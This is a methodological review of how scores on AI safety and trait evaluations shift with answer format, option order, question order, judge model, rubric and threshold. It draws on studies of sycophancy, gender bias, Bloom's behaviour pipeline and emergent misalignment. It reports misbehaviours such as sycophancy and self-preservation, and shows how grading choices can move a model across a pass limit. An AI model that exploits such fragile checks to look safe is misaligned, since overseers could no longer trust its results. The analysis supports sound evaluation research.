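| Resistance to sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

These differences can't be attributed to format alone, because the scoring method also changed. For multiple choice, software extracted the chosen option and compared it with a key. For open questions, a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the reply using separate instructions for each test. The +19.6-point difference for sycophancy could come from models flattering less when they aren't shown a flattering option, from the judge accepting answers the key would have rejected, or from both. The result shows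 that two reasonable procedures can give very different scores for the same models on the same items, but it doesn't show that the models were safer in one format.

Some evidence counts against the explanation that the judge was simply too generous. A judge that was generous on every test would have raised the knowledge score too, but that score fell. The same judge graded the control test on facts about AI, and the score barely changed. However, that test had only 10 items, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points. A language model also reviewed 30 of the open-ended answers on social bias and found no lenient verdicts. That review did not cover sycophancy, where the gap was four times as large, and the judge's instructions differed between tests. Gringras suggests a stronger check, in which people grade the answers without knowing which condition they came from. Having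 one judge grade the replies in both formats would also help separate the two explanations.

Part of the drop in general knowledge scores came from three of the 50 items, whose wording referred to the answer options and made little sense without them. Excluding these items reduced the gap for direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points. Removing the options changed the content of these items as well as their format, so they fail the equivalence test on both counts.

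With the map-reduce scaffold, Gringras put the options back into every call on 200 items and told the model to consider them. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety score for four of the five models tested, and none of it for Llama 4. An evaluator may therefore change the answer format unintentionally by running a test through different software.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 360 items about gender bias, and found that changing the answer format reversed the models' ranking. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing, and the question is who is bad at maths. Llama 3.1 8B chose "The girl" from a list of three options but wrote "Neither of them" without the list. Over all the items, Mistral 7B was the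 most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased with open questions, partly because models more often avoided naming anyone when they could write freely.

Merzlyakova and colleagues also used agreement scales, where the model rated a statement about the boy and a statement about the girl separately. The model could agree with both, which multiple choice does not allow. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may change the decision itself as well as how the model reports it.

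### How much of the sensitivity is a fault of the method?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each. When software scored a school science test by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a judge model read the full replies and compared them with the correct answer. This change in scoring also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92.

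The improvement was smaller on a harder science test, GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. People also checked a sample of answers from all six tests. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, for 73% of the questions, compared with 52% on GPQA Diamond. The verdict on many individual questions therefore still depended on the template, even though the average scores were steady.

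Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute prompt sensitivity to prompts that leave out the instructions. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers, using small open models. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2% to 3% across the full ones. Under minimal prompts, the permitted answers often had very low probabilities, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary. If researchers score a questionnaire by reading probabilities instead of sampling, the permitted answers should together have most of the probability.

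Clear instructions did not always help, and on a news classification task the full prompts did worse than the minimal ones. The most consistent remedy Pecher and colleagues found was to include two solved examples for each possible answer. This is risky in a trait test because each solved example includes an answer, and a model shown "I enjoy parties: 5" may give higher answers to the items that follow.

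Both objections justify discounting the most dramatic early results, such as Falcon's sharp drop in score over a single space. They don't explain why GPT-3.5 changed up to 16% of its answers when nearly all of them were valid. Both studies also used tests with correct answers, which a judge with an answer key can recognise even when they are worded differently. Trait items have no correct answer. If a model agrees with an item under one wording and disagrees under another, its answer has changed, and better parsing won't remove the difference.

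Poor scoring can also create effects that aren't there. An earlier version of Gringras's study used a keyword classifier, which searches replies for typical phrases of refusal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the judge model that replaced it was 0.35 over 11,622 replies. Gringras reports that the classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek's refusals appeared to soften by 14.2 points under the classifier but moved 3.6 points in the opposite direction under the judge. The classifier also flagged information leaks in 39.3% of the scaffold's intermediate calls, compared with 4.4% under the judge. The fifth finding, a drop in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, was about the same with both methods, at 15.3 and 13.7 points.

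The treatment of unreadable answers also affects the score. For Gemini 3 Pro in the ReAct scaffold, the multiple-choice safety score fell by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and rose by 0.6 points when Gringras left them out. Reporting both results takes little extra work and shows whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

### Why some shifts change the ranking and others don't

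The score of a model under a particular wording has five parts:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the wording + interaction + random draw

The effect of the wording is the shift that all the models share, which leaves the ranking as it was. The interaction is whatever the wording does to one model beyond that shared shift, and it can change the ranking. The same arithmetic applies to answer formats, although a difference between formats is not random error. The sycophancy results from *Safety Under Scaffolding* contain a good deal of both:

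| Model | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference (points) | Departure from the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 | −16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 | +13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 | −3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 | +11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 | −5.3 |

GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice questions but 15 points lower on open questions. If we count only one answer per item and treat the four percentages as independent, this 30-point swing has a standard error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On general knowledge, however, every model scored 7 to 11 points lower without the answer options. Because the drops were similar, they could change the order only of models whose scores were already close.

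When several wordings are equivalent, the evaluator can average over them to reduce the error from the interaction between model and wording. Suppose the shared effect of a wording has a standard deviation of 10 points and the interaction has a standard deviation of 4 points. If two models answer the same single wording, the shared effect cancels, and the interaction gives the difference between their scores a standard error of √(2 × 4²), or about 5.7 points. Using eight wordings for both models reduces the standard error to 2.0 points.

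The shared effect does matter when the two scores come from different prompts, as they may when an evaluator compares figures that two companies published separately. The standard error is then √(2 × (10² + 4²)), or about 15 points. The shared effect also matters when a developer compares a score with a fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of sycophantic answers, because rewording the prompt could move every model across the limit at once.

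## How much does a score depend on the order of options and questions?

A model's answer can also change when every word of a question stays the same and only the order changes. An evaluator has to list the answer options in some order and usually gives them letters or numbers. If the questions share one conversation, they need an order too. These choices can affect a score in four ways:

- **Position.** The model favours a place in the list, such as the first or the last, whatever option is there.
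- **Label.** The model favours a letter or number, such as "A", whatever option it belongs to.
- **Scale direction.** The average rating changes when the scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" instead of the other way round.
- **Earlier questions.** The questions and answers already in the conversation influence the next answer.

Reversing a scale moves most of the options to a new position and often gives them a new number, so a model that prefers certain positions or labels can score differently on the reversed scale. Reversing the options doesn't remove a tendency to agree with everything, because a model with that tendency still picks "agree" in its new position.

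### Why reruns don't reveal the problem

If every run lists the options in the same order, a preference for the first option is a systematic error, which more runs can't reveal or remove. *CAPE* gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire at temperature 0, with each item in a separate conversation. It ran the questionnaire three times without changes, and three times with the order of the five answer options varied (original, reversed and shuffled). The table shows the percentage of items on which a model gave the same answer all three times.

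| Model | Three identical runs | Three option orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 100% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.2% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 92.5% | 54.2% |

An evaluator who only reran the test without changing the order would have found three of these models perfectly consistent. Yet one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the same answer under all three orders on only 8.3% of items, compared with the 4% expected from picking options at random. This measure is strict because it counts even a move from "very accurate" to "moderately accurate" as a change. Even so, an item's score differed between two orders by an average of 0.57 to 1.17 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. All seven models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence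 about current ones.

Reversing the order of the options can change a score enough to alter its interpretation. In *R.U.Psycho?*, the researchers gave three models the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, numbered from 0 for no symptom to 3 for the most severe. They collected 5,250 answers per model, or 250 per question. In the standard order, Qwen scored in the range for normal mood, GPT-4o mini for mild mood disturbance, and Llama for moderate depression. The researchers then reversed the options and renumbered them, so that 0 was the most severe, and converted the answers back to the original scale. The scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell into a lower severity level, while Qwen's rose slightly.

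The falls are consistent with models favouring later options or higher numbers, which indicate more depression in the standard version and less in the reversed one. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because the first option was always numbered 0. The inventory is also well known, and a model that has learned that 0 means "healthy" might keep choosing 0 after the reversal, which would raise its score.

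In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of scale direction on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, a survey of social and political attitudes. They had a small model, Phi-3-mini, represent ten groups of people, such as Germans or conservatives. For each group, they tried both a persona prompt and a copy of the model fine-tuned on posts from a matching Reddit forum. They drew 500 answers to each question and reversed the scale for a random half of them. After they converted the answers to a common scale from 0 to 1, the averages for the two directions differed by about 0.20. With persona prompts, the average was about 0.47 in the original direction and 0.26 in the reversed one.

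Random sampling can't explain a gap of that size. Based on the variance that Williams and colleagues report for the persona prompts, the standard error from 250 answers to each of 193 questions is only about 0.001. In every group, the model leaned towards options later in the list. Because the gap appeared with both methods, the researchers attribute it to the underlying model, and they suggest that the model's small size may be one reason the effect is so strong.

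Reversing the scale shifted the fine-tuned copies by different amounts, so it also affected comparisons between them. The Middle Eastern copy averaged higher than the conservative copy in the original direction (0.52 against 0.45) but lower with the scale reversed (0.25 against 0.32). These averages cover 193 assorted questions and aren't trait scores, but comparisons on a trait scale given in only one direction could depend on that direction in the same way.

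### Is it the position or the letter?

An experimenter has to move the letters independently of the positions to tell a preference for "A" from a preference for the first option. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that did this with older models. On 1,000 balanced questions, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Moving the letters to other positions changed the imbalance very little, while removing them reduced it sharply in GPT-3.5 and by about half in the small model Falcon-7B. For those models, the letter mattered more than the position. Without letters, however, the evaluator has to score the probability of each option's text, which lowered accuracy on two knowledge tests by 2.1 and 7.0 percentage points.

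Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran the most thorough check of order effects in recent models. Their main experiment measures how often a model abandons its answer when a user disagrees. They replayed a conversation in which the model had judged an action wrong or acceptable, added one line of disagreement from the user, and asked for the answer again. A control conversation left out that line. They tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and varied the order of the options in both the original question and the request to answer again.

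Most of the effects were small. Reversing the options in the original question detectably changed the measured effect of the pushback in only 5 of 60 comparisons, and never by more than 8.5 percentage points. In their first answers, before any pushback, the models favoured the option listed first by 2.1 percentage points. Swapping the letters had no effect.

GPT-5-mini was the exception, accounting for most of the 20 detectable effects among 90 comparisons of option order in the final request. When it could reply freely, its answers shifted by 15.8 points towards the verdict listed first. They shifted towards the option listed last by 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format and by 12.9 points in a choice between two lettered verdicts. A position correction worked out in one format would therefore have made this model's scores worse in another.

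Most of the moral questions were easy for the models, which may be why the order mattered so little. In 82.7% of cases, a model gave the same first answer to a question in all 33 draws, across both orders. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute position effects to questions where a model is undecided between its top choices. A trait test may contain many more such questions, since neither answer is wrong.

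### Counterbalancing an item with two options

Counterbalancing means asking the same item in different orders and averaging the results. Suppose an item asks whether the model would go along with a user's mistaken claim or correct it. The model chooses "go along" 70% of the time when that option comes first, and 50% of the time when it comes second. If position adds the same amount in one order as it subtracts in the other, then:

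preference = (0.70 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.60

position effect = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.10

An evaluator who always lists "go along" first will get a score near 0.70. The standard error is 0.046 with 100 runs and 0.0046 with 10,000, but the score is still 0.10 too high. Splitting the 100 runs equally between the two orders gives an unbiased estimate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.048. Counterbalancing takes almost no extra work if the evaluator already planned to run each item several times. It doubles the number of runs only if the plan was to ask each item once.

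These two versions can't show whether the 0.10 comes from the position or from the letter, because the first option is always A. That takes four versions. In this invented example, the first position adds 0.04 and the letter A adds 0.06:

| "Go along" appears | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The average of all four is again 0.60. The top row averages 0.64 and the bottom row 0.56, so the position effect, which is half the difference, is 0.04. The columns average 0.66 and 0.54, so the letter effect is 0.06. An evaluator who only wants to remove the bias can use the usual two versions, with A always first, because their average cancels both effects.

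### Rotating four options

Four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120, but cyclic rotation needs only as many orders as there are options. The evaluator repeatedly moves the first option to the end of the list until every option has been in every position once. In a hypothetical example, a model's preferences for options W, X, Y and Z are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The first position adds 0.08 to an option's probability, the second adds nothing, the third subtracts 0.03 and the fourth subtracts 0.05.

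| Option | Order WXYZ | Order XYZW | Order YZWX | Order ZWXY | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| X | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In the order XYZW, the model appears to prefer X to W. The averages recover the original preferences because each option receives all four position effects, which add up to zero.

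Rotation puts each option in every position equally often, but it keeps most of the same options next to each other. X comes directly after W in three of the four orders and never directly before it, so if W makes X look moderate by comparison, that effect remains. Rotation also doesn't suit rating scales, because a list that starts at "disagree", runs to "strongly agree" and then returns to "strongly disagree" is confusing. Evaluators usually reverse the scale instead, as Williams and colleagues did. But on a five-point scale the middle option is third in both directions, so reversal can't remove a model's preference for the third position.

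### When the average hides the changes

Another method needs fewer queries: ask each item once, but use different rotations for different items. Han's Korean study used this method for its main results and then tested how well it worked. Each of the study's ambiguous social questions has three options, and the correct one, "unknown", counts as an abstention. For the test, Han asked the safety-trained version of the model 1,402 items in all three rotations at temperature 0.

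The model abstained 92.6% of the time when "unknown" came first, 95.4% when it came second, and 95.2% when it came third. Always putting "unknown" first would have put the score 1.8 points below the average over the three positions. When the position varied between items, a single rotation was off by only 0.21 points. But on 7.8% of the items, or about 109, the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the position changed.

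The average stays steady because the switches largely cancel out. If 7.8% of items switch and each gets a random rotation, the average over Han's full set of 8,139 items should have a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Han tried ten random assignments on the full set and found a standard deviation of 0.17. The average would vary much more on a 50-item test, where the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

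Even the small variation on the full set changed whether the model passed. Han had decided in advance that the model would pass if it abstained on at least 93% of items. The ten assignments gave scores from 92.60% to 93.16%, so the model failed under eight of them and passed under two. Han reports the verdict as sensitive to format instead of choosing one assignment.

Varying the rotation between items is enough for measuring the overall abstention rate, unless the score is close to a threshold. It isn't enough for an evaluator who wants to know which questions the model gets wrong, or who picks out failed items for further training, because some of those items would have passed in another order. The share of items whose result changes with the order is worth reporting next to the average, and measuring it requires asking at least a sample of items in every rotation.

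Averaging over orders also cancels the position effect only if the effect raises and lowers the probability by equal amounts, which fails near 0 and 1. Suppose the model's preference for an option is 0.97 and the position effect is 0.10. The probability can't rise to 1.07, so the two orders give 1.00 and 0.87. Their average is 0.935, which is too low by 0.035, half of the 0.07 that was cut off. Huang and Zhang describe the same limit for yes-or-no questions, where they average over two opposite phrasings, "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?", to cancel a preference for the word "no".

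That preference also changed with the situation. Without pushback, no model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" on the moral questions exceeded 6.6 points. When the user firmly asserted the opposite view, Claude Sonnet 4.6's leaning moved 26.4 points towards "no". Every condition in the test therefore has to include the different versions, because an evaluator can't measure such a bias once under neutral conditions and subtract it from later scores.

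### Earlier questions in the same conversation

Many evaluators ask every question in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. *CAPE* objects that real users have long conversations, and it also gave the questionnaire with all the previous questions and answers left in. It tested four models with three question orders: random, grouped by trait, and cycling through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept much the same personality profile in all three, but the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the questions were grouped by trait.

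A further experiment suggests why. The models normally chose option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. When the researchers falsified the conversation so that every earlier answer was C, the two GPT models chose C for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini and Llama chose it every time. Gemini and Llama seem to have copied the earlier answers, either the letter C or the neutral opinion. Grouping items by trait would make such copying more harmful, since one early answer could spread through most of a scale.

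Copying can also make a model look more consistent. With the history left in, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer under all three option orders on 90.8% of items, compared with 45.0% in separate conversations. Its personality profile also differed greatly between the two procedures, so they don't measure the same thing.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, applied a more formal test from research on human surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, half the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and then whether Al Gore was, and the other half answered in the opposite order. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. Gore's was 68% first and 60% second. But the share of people who gave different answers about the two men hardly changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The QQ (quantum question)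 equality states that this share is the same in both orders:

P(answers differ, A asked first) = P(answers differ, B asked first)

The equality held closely across 72 sets of human data. It takes its name from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, but Kang proves that a much simpler process also satisfies it. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question independently. Let a and b be the probabilities of a yes to A and B when each is asked alone. The two answers then differ with probability (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]. Reversing the question order swaps a and b, which leaves this probability unchanged. If the respondent is more likely to repeat a yes than a no, the equality fails whenever a and b differ.

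Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. For each pair, he read the probability of each answer to the first question, placed each possible answer in the conversation in turn, and read the probabilities for the second question. He then reversed the order. The equality, which requires the share of differing answers to be the same in both orders, failed for 13 of the 18 pairs. Order effects can occur even when it holds. For one pair, the answers to both questions moved by 39 points while the share of differing answers stayed the same.

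As Kang stresses, these results are weak evidence about how the model forms its answers. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in most of the readings. The two answers then almost always agree or almost always differ, and a slight push can take the model from one extreme to the other. Kang also asked 13 of the pairs with the letters A and B assigned both ways, and swapping them changed the verdict on the equality for four. For a pair from a 1997 survey, the difference between the two orders was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 is not a good description of either result.

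Asking each question in a separate conversation removes the influence of earlier questions, which suits a trait score meant to describe answers to single questions. If the score is meant to describe a model in the middle of a long exchange, the evaluator should keep the history and vary the question order between runs. There are too many possible orders of 120 questions to try them all, but testing every model on the same random sample of orders shows how much the score depends on order.

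## How much depends on the model that does the grading?

Evaluators usually use a judge model to grade free responses. If they change the judge, reword its instructions or move the cut-off for a bad answer, the trait score can change even though the tested model's responses stay the same.

### From transcripts to a rate

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, is a good example of a judge pipeline. It measures one behaviour at a time, in four stages that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe:

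1. The evaluator describes the behaviour. One example is delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. A language model expands the description into detailed notes on what to look for.
2. A model uses the notes to invent scenarios that might bring out the behaviour.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the tested model, playing the user and simulating any software tools. This produces a transcript.
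4. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The trait score is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, using Claude Opus 4.1 for every evaluator role, including judge. They generated three suites of 100 transcripts for each model and behaviour, and their error bars show the standard deviation between suites.

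Bloom can write different scenarios for each suite, so the bars reflect variation between scenarios as well as randomness in the outputs of the tested model, the simulated user and the judge. They don't reflect the effects of anything the suites share, including the judge model, its instructions, the threshold of 7 and the model that plays the user. These choices can affect scores a great deal. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become more and more peppy during a conversation. With most models playing the user, its average score was about 6 points higher than the unmodified model's, but with GPT-5 the gap was 1 point.

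Three suites also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the suites' rates are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to about six times it.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts identically. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.86 for Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison probably favours the Claude models, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that those models made. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93.

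A correlation can't show whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient overall. Gupta and colleagues therefore also checked how often Opus 4.1 and the human labels fell in the same band: low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). The two agreed least often in the medium band, where a transcript may need only one more point to count towards the rate.

A Claude model may also be biased when it grades other Claude models or itself. Judges tend to favour their own text, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, and Claude models had the lowest rates overall in Bloom's results. But Opus 4.1 gave itself a rate of 85% for self-preservation, one of the highest in the comparison, so it can't have been lenient towards Claude in every case. Detecting a smaller bias would require grading the same transcripts with a judge from another company.

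### When one judge grades the same response again

The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of cases in which two gradings agree, but this can be misleading when one label is very common. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give an example. If two raters each use one label for 95% of items and the other label for 5%, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

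κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two raters in the example agree on 90% of items, their kappa is about −0.05. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, and it can treat a disagreement of three points on a scale as worse than a disagreement of one:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

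Researchers commonly treat 0.80 as the standard for good agreement on either statistic.

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how well judges agree with themselves. They ran three open models three times each, with the same prompts and settings, on MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbots' conversations or declares a tie. Agreement across runs, measured by alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the comparisons. Its alpha was higher, at 0.79, when it judged whether a summary was consistent with its source.

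Some of these low values may be due to the comparisons as well as the judges. Like any reliability coefficient, alpha falls when there is little real difference to detect, and human raters had an alpha of only 0.48 with one another on MT-Bench. The judges are also well behind current models, but newer judges are not always consistent either. When Gupta and colleagues had judges grade the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

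Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate, meaning the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict, averaged 13.6%. Most tasks were fairly stable, with a median flip rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of the tasks had flip rates above 20%.

Yagubyan also randomised which response came first from run to run, so the 13.6% mixes chance with position bias. A judge that always picked the first response would split its verdicts about evenly between the two responses, even with no randomness in its judgements. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and similar effects on the provider's servers. Position bias could explain them equally well,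 especially on one task where half of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still differed from the majority. Calculating the flip rate separately for each order would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Position bias also affects stronger judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a deliberately difficult test when the order of the responses was reversed. Pipelines like Bloom avoid this problem because the judge scores one transcript at a time.

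Yagubyan's judges also scored each response separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Differences between responses accounted for 58% of the variance in scores from GPT-4o-mini and 77% in scores from GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly all the responses were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so these percentages would probably be higher in a more varied sample.

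Random inconsistency in the judge largely averages out over many transcripts, as does random variation in the tested model's responses. Even if 13.6% of a judge's labels differed from its majority label, this would add a standard error of at most 3.4 percentage points to a rate from 100 transcripts, and 2.0 points to a rate from 300.

Grading each response several times reduces the noise further. On the summary task, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy against the human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off random sampling made the judges repeatable but slightly less accurate than an average sampled run. A repeatable judge may also be a poor one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with human ratings.

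### When two judges give different scores

Two judges can differ in severity, with one giving consistently lower scores, or they can disagree about particular cases. In this invented example, three judges score the same five transcripts for sycophancy.

| Transcript | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
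| Average | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Judge B always scores one point higher than Judge A, so their scores correlate perfectly even though B's flag rate is 1.5 times A's. Correlation between judges therefore doesn't show differences in severity. Judge C has the same average score and flag rate as A but flags transcript 3 instead of transcript 4, a disagreement that a comparison of overall rates would miss.

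As with the wording of a prompt, if one judge is stricter than another by the same amount for every model, the difference doesn't change the ranking. Disagreements about particular responses can change it if they depend on which model wrote the response, for example because one judge scores a particular model's style more highly.

Studies from 2026 report very different levels of agreement between judges. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families had an alpha of 0.87 on 250 responses. The sample included 50 responses from each fifth of the score range, a wider spread of quality than most samples have, which tends to raise alpha. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which tends to lower agreement. The majority verdicts of Yagubyan's two judges matched on 22 of the 29 tasks, for a kappa of 0.51.

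*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares how two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, classified millions of responses as misaligned or not. Their average kappa over eight kinds of behaviour was 0.80. Agreement was above 0.88 for abusive content and discrimination but only 0.61 for sycophancy, which suggests that sycophancy scores depend more on the choice of judge. Both judges ranked the eight tested models in the same order. Their scores for a model never differed by more than 0.03, while scores across models ranged from 0.00 to 0.57. Each score measures how much a model changed during fine-tuning, and a judge that is too strict will be too strict both before and after, so much of the difference in strictness between the judges cancels.

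Absolute rates don't have this protection. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) shows how much they can change with the judge in research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data and had two judges grade the same responses. For a model trained to express unpopular tastes in art and music, the share of misaligned responses was 3.72% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini. For a model trained on questions about manure and similar subjects, the shares were 3.15% and 5.18%. GPT-5 mini was stricter in both cases, but it's unclear from the rates alone whether it flagged the same responses as GPT-4o mini plus others, or largely different ones.

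### When the rubric changes

A judge also needs a rubric, the instructions on what to look for and what each score means. Yagubyan wrote two rubrics with the same meaning and tried both on ten tasks with both judges, using 20 runs per combination. The majority verdict changed between rubrics in 5 of the 20 pairs of task and judge. Chance is a less likely explanation for a change in the majority of 20 runs than for a change in a single verdict, although verdicts on some tasks were split almost evenly under either rubric.

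Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose a way to separate the effects of the wording from real differences between responses. They made three small changes to each rubric, adding typing errors, inserting line breaks or replacing some verbs and adjectives with synonyms, and examined seven judges at temperature 0. They then fitted a model from educational testing, which treats each version of the rubric like an exam question and each response like a student:

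P(score of k or more) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (θ − bₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, which is the same under every version of the rubric. Each version has its own a, which measures how sharply the scores separate good responses from bad ones, and its own thresholds bₖ, which set how good a response must be to reach a score of k. Suppose a is 2 and θ is 1. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, the response has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If replacing a word in the rubric with a synonym makes the judge stricter and raises the threshold to 1, the same response has a 50% chance.

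Choi and colleagues measure how tightly responses with the same score cluster in quality. They consider a rubric stable if this clustering varies by less than 10% of its average across differently worded versions. They also calculate the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between responses rather than uncertainty, and look for at least 0.7. If the share is low, they attribute the problem to the judge model. If the share is high but the clustering varies too much across versions, the rubric is the likely problem.

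The method has two limits for trait scores. It estimates quality from the judge's own scores, so if the judge likes long answers under every version of the rubric, length counts as quality. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the estimates with human ratings afterwards. They also treat a full rewrite of the rubric as a new instrument that needs its own check, so passing the test with a few typing errors is little evidence of how the judge would score under an independently written rubric.

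Some rubrics may push the judge towards a particular answer. The standard rubric for emergent misalignment begins by telling the judge that the evaluator is worried the model might be harmful, and *Position* warns that such phrases could bias the scores. Scores also depend on how much of the conversation the judge sees. One set of questions in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* challenges the tested model with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the judge saw only this challenge and the reply, it could mark a short but sensible reply as incoherent. Adding the earlier conversation to the coherence rubric raised the scores.

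### When the threshold moves

Studies of emergent misalignment usually count a coherent response as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100. *Position* shows that the misalignment rate can change substantially if a score of exactly 30 also counts. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rate for a model fine-tuned on legal data rose from 26.87% to 42.00%, because about 15% of the responses scored exactly 30.

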